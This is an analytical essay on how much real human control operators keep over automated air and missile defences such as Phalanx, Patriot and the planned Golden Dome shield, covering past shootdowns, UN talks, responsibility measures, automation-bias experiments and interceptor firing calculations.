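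Turkey then said it read the draft's paragraph on human control as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised earlier, "including for self-protection", without requiring constant direct control. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits that description almost exactly. Turkey's statement doesn't bind anyone else, but no other delegation asked to speak when the chair invited further comments.

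The group adopted its report by consensus that Friday. Austria's delegate complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few countries had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC had already objected in August that the draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Without that limit, the text allows a wider range of targets, but this makes no difference to a gun that fires only at missiles. Russia's delegate saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each country to decide what form human control should take.

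### The decision of November 2026

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

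Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". The conference's president expected the next two years of talks to clarify which weapons countries could prohibit and which they could only regulate. Under the draft so far, close-in guns would be regulated rather than prohibited. For now, the decision places no new limits on them, so a navy that uses Phalanx in automatic mode can continue to do so.

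### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so its exact terms are unclear.

If being involved means approving each shot, both navies would have to stop using close-in guns in automatic mode. If it means making the decision that leads to the shot, a captain who switches on the gun beforehand is already involved, and neither navy has to change anything. The word "always" fits both readings, because it doesn't specify which decision a person has to make.

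The agreement may not apply to these guns, because Phalanx applies a few fixed tests of distance, course and speed, which many people would not call AI. The Pentagon seems to agree. An official told Bloomberg, in the report that NDTV carried, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if Phalanx doesn't count as AI.

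Both navies have close-in guns, and neither is likely to give up automatic mode over an unwritten agreement, so the looser reading of "involved" is more plausible. But that reading restricts very little, because a captain who switched the gun on yesterday and is now asleep would still count as involved in today's shot. To restrict such a gun, the two countries would have to agree on what it may fire at, where, and how soon a person must renew the authorisation. Compliance would be hard to check, because the gun looks the same from outside in either mode.

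## Golden Dome: automation that increases with the threat

A captain who puts a Phalanx in automatic mode lets one gun defend one ship. Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would need similar permission for weapons across the country and eventually in orbit. Its director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, wants commanders to be able to change the level of automation as a threat develops, from a person approving every shot to computers doing everything.

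### The shield in late 2026

President Trump ordered the shield in January 2025 to protect the country against every kind of missile attack. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein now plans to build it in two stages. By 2028 it should be able to stop an attack by a state such as North Korea, or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The full version should follow by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does everything Trump asked for, but the Pentagon had refused to brief the office on the actual design.

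Much of the equipment already exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists early-warning satellites and several large radars among the sensors that Golden Dome may use. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) counts 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, which hit warheads in space. It also counts 15 Patriot battalions and eight batteries of THAAD, an Army system that hits shorter-range missiles on their way down. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 shield could be little more than the Alaskan interceptors plus some Patriot and THAAD batteries.

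The orbital interceptors are still prototypes. Twelve companies have been competing for up to $3.2 billion over four rounds of tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. On 1 December Interfax-Ukraine, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing the satellites' control software because they had not got through the first round. In August, before seeing the results, Guetlein had said that all the competitors would go on to the second round.

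The command system would turn these weapons into one shield. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* quotes Guetlein calling it a "glue layer" over each weapon's existing command systems. A radar in one state could then guide an interceptor from another. An Army general describes this as "any sensor, best shooter" in Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026).

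DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that nine companies are guiding its development, and that the first large tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons. The programme's deputy director said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) says that details are scarce. The public therefore cannot tell how difficult the tests were or what the operators did in them. In October, the task force that will prepare the system for use was still working out how to operate it.

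### Who changes the level, and how

In August Guetlein said that operators should be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes a fuller version from 14 September, in which he said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. Aegis, an earlier system, also offers a choice of modes.

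Such a scale needs a rule for changing the level, a person with the authority to change it, and a way to reverse the change. Guetlein's remarks cover none of these. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which shots the system would then take and which it would not.

The rule for raising the level of automation is hardest to write for a surprise attack, which the 2028 version is supposed to stop. The level would still be set for peacetime, so somebody would have to raise it after the first launch, with perhaps a minute or two to do so. The computer could raise the level itself when it detects several launches, but then one false alarm would both produce false targets and take the decision away from the people who might have doubted them.

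An enemy who learned the rule could also exploit it, for example by using decoys to trigger automatic mode and make the system waste interceptors. Keeping the rule secret may not be possible. Guetlein says that hackers began attacking the programme's contractors two days after the Senate confirmed him.

Keeping the decision with people helps only if they know who may make it. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that in December 2023 drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and no one had the authority to act. For Golden Dome, the natural choice to hold that authority is US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the country. It would also need deputies elsewhere, because a strike on the leadership might kill whoever normally changes the level of automation.

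Changing the level of automation can itself be dangerous. The Patriot battery that killed Nathan White fired as soon as a launcher became ready, and Golden Dome would have to avoid the same failure on a much larger scale. If dozens of tracks are waiting for approval when a commander raises the level, the system should not fire at all of them just because the setting changed.

If communications fail, an interceptor satellite in automatic mode cannot receive the order to stop and will stay in that mode. A time limit would solve this by ending permission for automatic operation after, say, ten minutes unless a commander renewed it. But an enemy could then jam the link, wait ten minutes and attack. A designer has to decide which failure is worse, and the answer may differ between an interceptor in Alaska and one passing over China.

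### Matching interceptors to missiles

Choosing a target for a ship's gun is fairly simple, because every missile that matters is heading for the ship and there is one gun to stop it. A national shield must assign targets to many interceptors in different places, each of which can reach only some of the missiles.

Suppose that three interceptors face three missiles and each can reach all of them. One interceptor has a choice of three missiles, the next has two left and the last has one, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to pair them. For n interceptors and m objects, with no more than one interceptor for each object, the number of pairings is

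m × (m − 1) × … × (m − n + 1)

Decoys increase m, and with it the number of pairings.

| Interceptors | Pairings with the same number of missiles | Pairings if each missile also brings one decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 120 |
| 5 | 120 | 30,240 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | About 670 billion |

No person could compare these pairings in the time available, but a computer can find the best one-to-one matching for ten interceptors and ten missiles without checking them all. Standard methods take something like a thousand steps, which a computer completes in far less than a second. The problem becomes much harder to solve exactly if several interceptors may go after the same missile, though a good approximate answer would usually be enough. The main difficulty is determining the chance that each interceptor will hit, which objects are real, and how many interceptors to keep for the next wave, all of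 which the computer needs before it can match them.

A good plan can also contain shots that look wrong on their own. Suppose interceptor A has an 80 per cent chance of hitting missile 1 and a 70 per cent chance of hitting missile 2, while interceptor B's chances are 70 and 10 per cent. If A takes missile 1, its easier target, B is left with missile 2, and together they stop 0.9 missiles on average. If they swap targets, they stop 1.4. An officer asked to approve only A's shot would see it aimed at the harder target and might well refuse.

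So in a large attack, approving shots one at a time would be a poor way to control the defence, even if there were time. A commander could more sensibly approve a whole plan or set its priorities, such as which cities or bases to protect first.

### Three minutes of boost

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides an intercontinental missile's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and finally falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

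The boost phase is attractive to a defender because the exhaust is bright and one hit can destroy the missile before it releases its warheads and decoys. But the boost phase may be shorter than the society's range suggests. *The "Golden Dome"*, an April 2026 physics talk, gives about 170 seconds for a typical solid-fuel missile, and notes that a missile need not burn that long to reach an American city. China is building hundreds of solid-fuel missiles, according to the 2026 Senate testimony *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*.

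A rough calculation shows how a delay in firing would reduce an interceptor's reach. This assumes that the sensors need 30 seconds to detect a launch and work out the missile's course, and that an interceptor in orbit averages 4 kilometres per second. If the interceptor leaves at once, it has 140 seconds and can reach a missile 560 kilometres away. If a person takes 20 seconds to approve the shot, it can reach only 480 kilometres, and the area it covers shrinks by about a quarter. The Pentagon would then need roughly a third more satellites to cover the same area.

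Unlike a close-in gun, Golden Dome can make up for the seconds lost to human approval by adding satellites. Interfax-Ukraine cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of more than $700 billion for the network of interceptors. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of satellites, making up for those 20 seconds would add about $250 billion. The assumptions are crude, and the figure could easily be off by half, but it explains why a designer would want to remove the need for human approval.

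In this phase, an interceptor fired by mistake could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or even astronauts, over or near the country that launched it. That country might see this as an attack, so automatic fire here carries some of the danger of automatic retaliation.

While the warhead coasts through space, time is much less of a problem. An officer can easily approve a shot at a single North Korean missile in 20 minutes. Knowing which object to shoot at is harder, because without air to slow it down, a light decoy travels along with the warhead.

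### Where machine learning comes in

Guetlein wants AI to combine the data from all the sensors, pick the best weapon for each threat, guide the shot and assess the damage. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies in September 2026 for software that could do the first of these tasks. According to Military Times, the software should turn video, radar data, satellite images and intelligence reports into a picture of missile and space threats within five seconds, and preferably two. It should also produce "confidence-scored alerts" that an analyst, a supervised system or a fully automatic one could use.

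The request is not explicitly for Golden Dome. A five-second delay would be too long for steering an interceptor, because a missile near the end of its boost phase covers about 35 kilometres in that time. The software would be more useful for identifying what the sensors have found and deciding whether to raise the level of automation.

A captain can read the fixed tests that Phalanx applies to a target's course and speed, and work out beforehand whether an airliner would pass them. Such tests can't distinguish a warhead from decoys in space, which move exactly as it does. That requires subtler signs, such as how an object wobbles or how quickly it cools.

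A learned classifier can detect such signs. Engineers show it many labelled examples, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Its output is usually a score, such as a 93 per cent chance that an object is a warhead. Nobody can read its rule as a captain can read a speed limit. It may also fail on objects unlike those in the examples, which is a serious weakness here because the enemy chooses the decoys and the engineers have few, if any, recordings of real attacks.

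Even an accurate classifier can waste many interceptors. If an attack contains 10 warheads and 190 decoys and pieces of debris, a classifier that is right about 95 per cent of the objects of each kind will label about 19 objects as warheads, and half of those will be harmless. Firing two interceptors at each would use 38 of the 44 in Alaska and California. Someone also has to choose the threshold score at which the system fires, and that choice matters as much as the level of automation. A lower threshold lets fewer warheads through but wastes more interceptors.

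Fixed rules can also be bad, as the loss of the Tornado showed, but the British inquiry could read Patriot's criteria afterwards and explain what was wrong with them. With a learned classifier, investigators might find only that the score was too high. The Defense Innovation Unit complains that the threat models in existing tools are hard to keep current. If engineers update the classifier often, a commander who authorised automatic fire in January may have a different system by March, so each update should require new tests and a new authorisation.

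### The case for full automation, and the missing rules

Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, made the strongest case for automation in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025). She argued that a large attack leaves no time for a person in the loop or on it, and that only "fully autonomous command and control" would work. La Nación reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, wants a network that responds in milliseconds.

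Porter's argument is convincing for hundreds of missiles in their boost phase, but one of her examples proves less than she suggests. An interceptor chasing a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, has less than about seven seconds between its last update from the ground and the moment its own seeker finds the target. The interceptor must therefore steer itself, as many missiles already do. But those seconds come after someone has decided to fire, so they don't show that a person had no time to approve the launch.

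She also expects that no commander would have a complete picture of the battle, because communications would fail and the computers would decide locally. This is hard to reconcile with Guetlein's plan, since whoever changes the level of automation needs to know what is happening. The two are compatible only if the commander chooses the level early, based on intelligence or the first few launches, and then leaves the battle to the computers.

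Others think a person could still supervise. Defense One (2025) quotes an industry speaker who would move people from in the loop to on the loop and cut a crew of a dozen to two. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that the Army planned to define what operators do at each terminal before adding AI. That order is sensible, because Patriot's designers had simply given operators whatever tasks the computer couldn't do.

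Some critics doubt the weapons more than the decision-making. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue that interceptors in orbit would be expensive and brittle, and that Russia and China could easily find ways round them. The American Physical Society concluded that no missile defence developed so far had proved effective against realistic intercontinental attacks. If these critics are right, faster decisions would not make the shield effective, but it could still fire at the wrong target.

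Gopalaswamy and Dant think the weapons are worth building, but call the layer between sensor and shooter the one that Golden Dome "most needs and has least examined". They searched the contracts awarded so far and found interceptors, satellites and launches, but no rule connecting sensor to shooter and no test of one. Their criticism may be slightly unfair, since nine companies are working on the command system and the Pentagon has tested it. But the public accounts of those tests describe software and data links, and do not mention a rule for when the system may fire by itself.

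Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's Home Front Command as a model. It can warn civilians within seconds of a radar detection without anyone approving each warning, because people wrote the rules in advance. This is a good example of prior authorisation, but warnings are much easier to automate than interceptors, because a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false shot can destroy another country's rocket. Israel has also tried its rules on thousands of real launches, whereas the rules for interceptors in orbit would have to rely almost entirely on simulations and tests, at least until the first real attack.

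## Whether a supervising operator has real control

Guetlein's scale for Golden Dome, from a person approving every shot to full automation, is based on the assumption that a person who approves shots controls the weapon. The international relations researchers Bode and Watts (2021) doubt this. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, they argue that decades of automation have left air-defence operators with a role that is very small but almost impossible to perform well.

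### The catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 countries have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper. Another eleven, including Patriot, defend a wider area, and six are mainly for stopping ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts deliberately included systems that campaigners considered unproblematic and systems that had shot down airliners, so the catalogue is not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate how often such systems fail.

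Each entry describes the system's history, users, range, targets and upgrades, and what its computer can do without a person. Where Bode and Watts found figures, they also recorded the response time and the number of targets the system can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much is left for people to do.

The catalogue's information comes from manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks, databases and the press. Companies may exaggerate or play down what their products do by themselves, depending on the audience. The rules that crews follow are mostly secret, so the catalogue is a better guide to what a system can do than to how an army or navy uses it. Bode and Watts describe the entries as indicative.

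A system's response time does not measure how long a person has to decide. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone could deliberate about a shot and abort it in the six seconds or so that several close-in weapons reportedly take to respond, but the crew may also have time before the system has to start. If a ship has 26 seconds to launch an interceptor, a system that needs six seconds leaves the crew 20, while one that needs 16 leaves ten. Faster automation can therefore give people more time to think, provided that the system waits for them. The number of targets is a better indicator of whether an operator has real control. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36 at once, and no operator could give each of them more than a glance during an attack.

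### Two senses of "meaningless"

Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In a particular engagement, the system may be so fast, complex and demanding that its operators cannot deliberate about the shot. Control has also become less meaningful over time, as designers have automated one task after another.

The evidence about particular engagements comes mainly from five shootdowns, including the Vincennes case and the two Patriot cases from 2003. The other two, like the Vincennes case, involved airliners. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile system destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The launch vehicle was operating alone in a field, without the command vehicle and large radar that normally support it. Its crew probably had no access to civilian air-traffic data and may have mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian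 military transport.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1, a short-range Russian system, at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier, and its air-defence network had warned crews that cruise missiles were coming. According to Iranian officials, the operator had about ten seconds to decide and tried to contact his superiors for authorisation, but could not get through.

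Bode and Watts find similar problems across the five cases. Operators did not know the system's weaknesses, had a poor understanding of what was around them, and lacked time or training. Some trusted the computer too much. Building on Hawley's work on Patriot crews, they argue that governments blame "human error" too readily when the system's design made the error likely.

This account of the operators' difficulties is convincing, but it does not show that automation caused all five losses. People approved the shots at the Iranian airliner and, on the best evidence, at the Tornado. Bode and Watts think the Tor crew was probably in manual mode too, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer would not have misclassified it. If they are right, the computer's test for cruise missiles might have prevented the loss of Flight 752. The Buk's mode is unknown,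 so the F/A-18 is the only clear case of automatic fire.

Speed also explains less about these shootdowns than one might expect. The captain of the Vincennes knew about the airliner for almost four minutes before he decided to fire, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, according to the British inquiry. The Buk and Tor crews mainly needed better information, and a link to civilian air-traffic control would probably have helped them more than a less automated weapon. The study also leaves out cases in which people prevented a mistaken shot, such as when Patriot officers held their fire at false tracks.

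The claim that control has declined over time fits Patriot well, because the US Army added automation while cutting its crews' training. It does not fit Phalanx, which was already fully automatic in 1980 and later gained a camera that gave the operator more to do. Bode and Watts report a similar upgrade to the French Crotale, whose infrared camera helps operators distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone.

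Their best evidence that formal approval can mean little is an American law. Since 1987 it has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined such a decision, and Hawley thinks that in practice "a warm body" at the console satisfies the law.

### Control through earlier decisions

Some people who want strict limits on autonomous weapons accept automatic missile defence. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on such weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket-interception system seemed to remain under meaningful human control. According to Bode and Watts, the coalition's reasons were that the systems operate within tight limits and in relatively controlled surroundings, that they target munitions and not people, and that a person can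 override them.

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, makes a philosophical case that commanders can exercise control through decisions made before an attack. The commander of an Aegis ship can choose a different level of automation for each kind of threat, depending on where the ship is, and so does not have to make every decision during the attack. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets, if the information is equally good. On this view, safety justifies having a human in the loop only if the system works better with one.

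The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rule's author has information as good as that of someone who sees the target. A rule covers only what its author thought to include. The Jarrett's crew could have described an incoming missile accurately and still not foreseen that their Phalanx would lock on to the Missouri's chaff. Someone who sees the target may notice what the rule leaves out. When a Mach 2 missile is two kilometres away, nobody has time to act on what they notice, so relying on a rule loses very little. It loses much more when the crew has a minute, as with the Tornado.

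Bode and Watts argue that limits on targets, place and time can fail, so control at the moment of use is decisive. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, can question the computer's choice, and can abort an attack.

The loss of the Tornado only partly supports them. The operator did not catch the computer's mistake, but the Army might have prevented it by narrowing Patriot's criteria before the war, so the case is also an argument for better decisions in advance.

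It is also hard to see how anyone could question the computer's choice in the last two seconds of a supersonic attack. Taken literally, the condition that someone be able to do so would rule out automatic guns where the case for them is strongest. A captain can meet the other two conditions before an attack.

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, moves some way towards this position. Bode repeats the earlier criticism and argues that countries have come to accept this reduced role for operators without deliberately choosing it. But Bode also asks governments to specify what each person is there to do, throughout a system's life and not only when it is used. Possible purposes include correcting the system's mistakes, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, slowing decisions down and keeping someone accountable.

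The operator of a close-in gun can hardly correct the first burst, but can act as a fail-safe by switching the gun off before it fires at something else. The captain who chose the mode and the speed limits can be accountable for those choices.

Davidovic warns that human control can be an illusion even when there is enough time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct advice, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept it. An operator who later agrees with the computer may do so because the developers removed whatever used to raise doubts. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, having a person redo the computer's work loses much of the benefit of automation, but a person who doesn't redo it may contribute almost nothing.

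### Measuring a person's share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's share in an outcome as the uncertainty that remains once we know the automation's outputs, divided by the total uncertainty. For a weapon that classifies targets, the formula is

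Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (the weapon fires or holds), and Y is the computer's classification, which amounts to advice to fire or hold. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already knows the advice. The score is 0 if the advice completely determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the advice.

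Suppose that the computer advises firing half the time and holding half the time, and that the operator departs from either kind of advice 1 per cent of the time. Firing and holding are still equally likely overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains is

H(Z | Y) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

The operator therefore scores about 8 per cent. The table gives the scores for other rates.

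| How often the operator departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 8% |
| 5% of the time | 29% |
| 20% of the time | 72% |
| 50% of the time | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

An operator who always does the opposite scores zero, because anyone who knows the advice can still predict the outcome.

The score measures the operator's influence, not the quality of their judgement, so random overrides also raise it. Suppose the computer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, equally often in both directions. A perfect supervisor, who overrides it only when it is wrong, scores 29 per cent. An operator who overrides it at random 20 per cent of the time scores 72 per cent but is wrong in 23 per cent of cases.

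The score also depends on how often the computer advises firing, which is rare in real air defence. If it advises firing at one track in 100, and the operator vetoes half of those shots but accepts all advice to hold, the score is 22 per cent. That considerably understates the control of an operator who prevents half of all shots.

Douer and Meyer also calculate what share a perfectly rational operator would have. In their model, the operator combines the computer's advice with a separate source of information. The operator's share depends mainly on how well the operator and the computer can each distinguish targets from harmless objects. They measure this ability as the gap between the average readings for the two kinds of object, relative to the random spread of the readings. In their main example, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the computer's ability is more than double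 the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

This helps explain the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew had almost no information that did not come from the computer. A rational operator with no independent information follows the computer and scores zero, even if the weapon cannot fire without the operator's approval. A camera or a link to headquarters could raise the operator's share by supplying such information, but a second approval button would not.

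An operator can also have more influence if they disagree strongly with the designers about how bad a wrong shot is compared with a missed target, because they then rely less on the computer's advice. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the computer is three times as good as the operator at recognising targets, but such a disagreement raises the operator's share of the influence from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

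The model's main weakness for missile defence is that it leaves out time, so it can give the same score to an operator who has to approve a shot and one who can only veto it. Bode and Watts similarly argue that when a system works at machine speed, approval becomes little more than a brief chance to veto. But if the operator runs out of time, a weapon that needs approval won't fire and a missile may hit the ship, whereas a weapon that fires unless vetoed may kill a friendly pilot.

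The score can be roughly corrected for a weapon that follows the computer's advice to fire or hold unless someone intervenes. An operator who would depart from the advice 20 per cent of the time, but can act in time in only one engagement out of ten, changes 2 per cent of the outcomes. If advice to fire and advice to hold are equally likely, the score falls from 72 to 14 per cent.

### What the experiments tested

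Real operators are not perfectly rational, and experiments can show how they treat a computer's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

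If the same pattern holds for weapons crews, a short introduction to a system could make them trust it without teaching them when to doubt it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem, though their training covered a particular weapon rather than AI in general.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friend or foe, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public.

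Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Even if training explains the result, a cadet answering a 12-minute survey is in a very different position from an operator at the end of a long watch.

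Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft approaching the Vincennes and left that to the crew, who misread or overlooked evidence. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis did when they write that it had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, and they also cite the incident as a case of people wrongly rejecting a computer's output. The crew had no such identification to reject, so experiments in which an algorithm labels a target "friend" or "foe" test a different mistake from the one they made.

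Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The operator of a more accurate weapon may therefore be less likely to notice when it makes a mistake, even though it makes fewer of them.

Neither aircraft experiment tested a veto. Participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, and nothing happened until they answered. But the supervisor of an automatic gun has to notice a mistake the system has already made and stop the shot in time. Public experiments on this task in air defence seem scarce. A good one would have participants watch a screen for hours with very few false alarms, and would count how many wrong shots and how many right shots they stopped.

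The reaction-time research gives a very rough idea of what such an experiment might find. In the test by Woods and colleagues, people choosing between two buttons pressed the wrong one about one time in fifteen. Suppose that an operator judges tracks equally well, and that 10 of a system's 1,000 shots are at harmless objects. The operator would stop about nine of those 10 shots, but also 66 of the 990 at real missiles, which is about seven right shots stopped for every wrong one. If the system instead made mistakes in two out of eleven engagements, as Patriot did in Iraq, the same operator would stop about three wrong shots for every right one.

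## The cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong shot

An operator who stops seven right shots for every wrong one may still do more good than harm, because the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. A ship that holds fire against a real missile may get another chance to shoot, but it cannot undo hitting an airliner. The simple numbers used here to show this balance are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

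### What a delay costs

Suppose that each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the missile, and that the shots are independent, so a miss doesn't change the odds for the next shot. The chance that the missile gets past n shots is

(1 − 0.7)ⁿ = 0.3ⁿ

With one shot, 30 per cent of missiles get through. With two, 9 per cent do, and with three, 2.7 per cent. Each lost chance to fire more than triples the number of missiles that hit the ship.

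*Optimizing VLS Firing Policy* (Templin, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, models a common pattern called "shoot-look-shoot", in which the ship fires, checks the result, and fires again if the incoming missile is still flying. The table applies this pattern to a Mach 2 missile that comes over the radar horizon at 27.6 kilometres. The assumed values are an average interceptor speed of 700 metres per second, a system reaction time of 8 seconds, and 2 seconds for each check. The interceptor must hit the missile at least 1.5 kilometres from the ship, the near end of the best range that the National Research Council gives for the Sea Sparrow.

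| Time for human approval | Where the interceptors meet the missile | Chances | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2, 5.0 and 1.9 km | 3 | 2.7% |
| 10 s before the first shot only | 7.8 and 3.3 km | 2 | 9% |
| 10 s before every shot | 7.8 km | 1 | 30% |

A ten-second decision is fast by the standards of the destroyer captains in the Red Sea. In the last row, the missile hits the ship just before the crew finishes approving the second shot. The crew could make time for that shot by approving the target once instead of approving each shot, or by deciding about the second shot while the first interceptor is still in flight.

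A ship can also make up for lost chances by firing several interceptors together. Firing three at once lets the same 2.7 per cent through but always uses three interceptors. If the ship has time to fire them one by one, it uses 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 on average. With time for two salvos, it should fire one interceptor and then, if that misses, two more, which uses 1.6 on average. Firing two and then one uses 2.09. Templin proves more generally that if all the interceptors are alike, later salvos should never be smaller than earlier ones.

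A delay may make a ship use more interceptors rather than leave it less protected. This matters because a ship that runs out must spend days sailing to a port to reload. Launchers also limit how quickly a ship can fire. The Rolling Airframe Missile launcher fires once every three seconds, according to the National Research Council, and a Mach 2 missile covers two kilometres in that time.

In 2001 the National Research Council warned that some missiles flew so fast and so low, and were so hard to detect, that a ship could fire only one interceptor. If such a missile came from a coast that cluttered the radar picture, the ship might not be able to fire at all.

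### Shots that fail together

In practice, several shots often fail for the same reason. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, describes shots that land close together but in the wrong place, for example because the aiming and launching systems are out of line. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, calls such problems common-mode failures. They include losing track of the missile, mistaking it for something harmless, and a fault in the command system. In Wilkening's model, the chance of stopping a missile with n shots is

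P × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

where P is the chance that no common-mode failure occurs, and k is the chance that each interceptor hits if none does.

Suppose that P is 90 per cent and k is 77.8 per cent. A single shot still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but two shots now let through 14 per cent of missiles and three let through 11 per cent. No number of interceptors can bring this below 10 per cent. The defence is much worse than the independent calculation suggests, but waiting for approval does less harm, because the third shot now stops only about 3.5 missiles in 100 instead of 6.3.

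An attacker can cause this kind of failure deliberately. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Russia had modified two types of ballistic missile to veer off course near their targets. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* reports that the interception rate in Ukraine fell from 37 per cent in August 2025 to 6 per cent in September. RUSI's *Iskander* cautions that the causes are unclear, and a single month's drop could have several. But if new missile software caused the drop, it reduced every interceptor's chance of a hit at once, so firing more of them would have helped less than the simple formula implies.

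The 70 per cent figure may be too high. Wilkening puts the chance that a Patriot interceptor hit its target in the 1991 Gulf War at 9 to 25 per cent, possibly lower, which is far below the original estimates. Even at 25 per cent, three independent shots at each missile would let 42 per cent through.

### Why most alarms can be false

Now suppose that a ship's computer watches 1,000 friendly tracks and one missile. It catches 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of friendly tracks. On average it raises 0.99 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is correct is

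0.99 / (0.99 + 5) ≈ 17%

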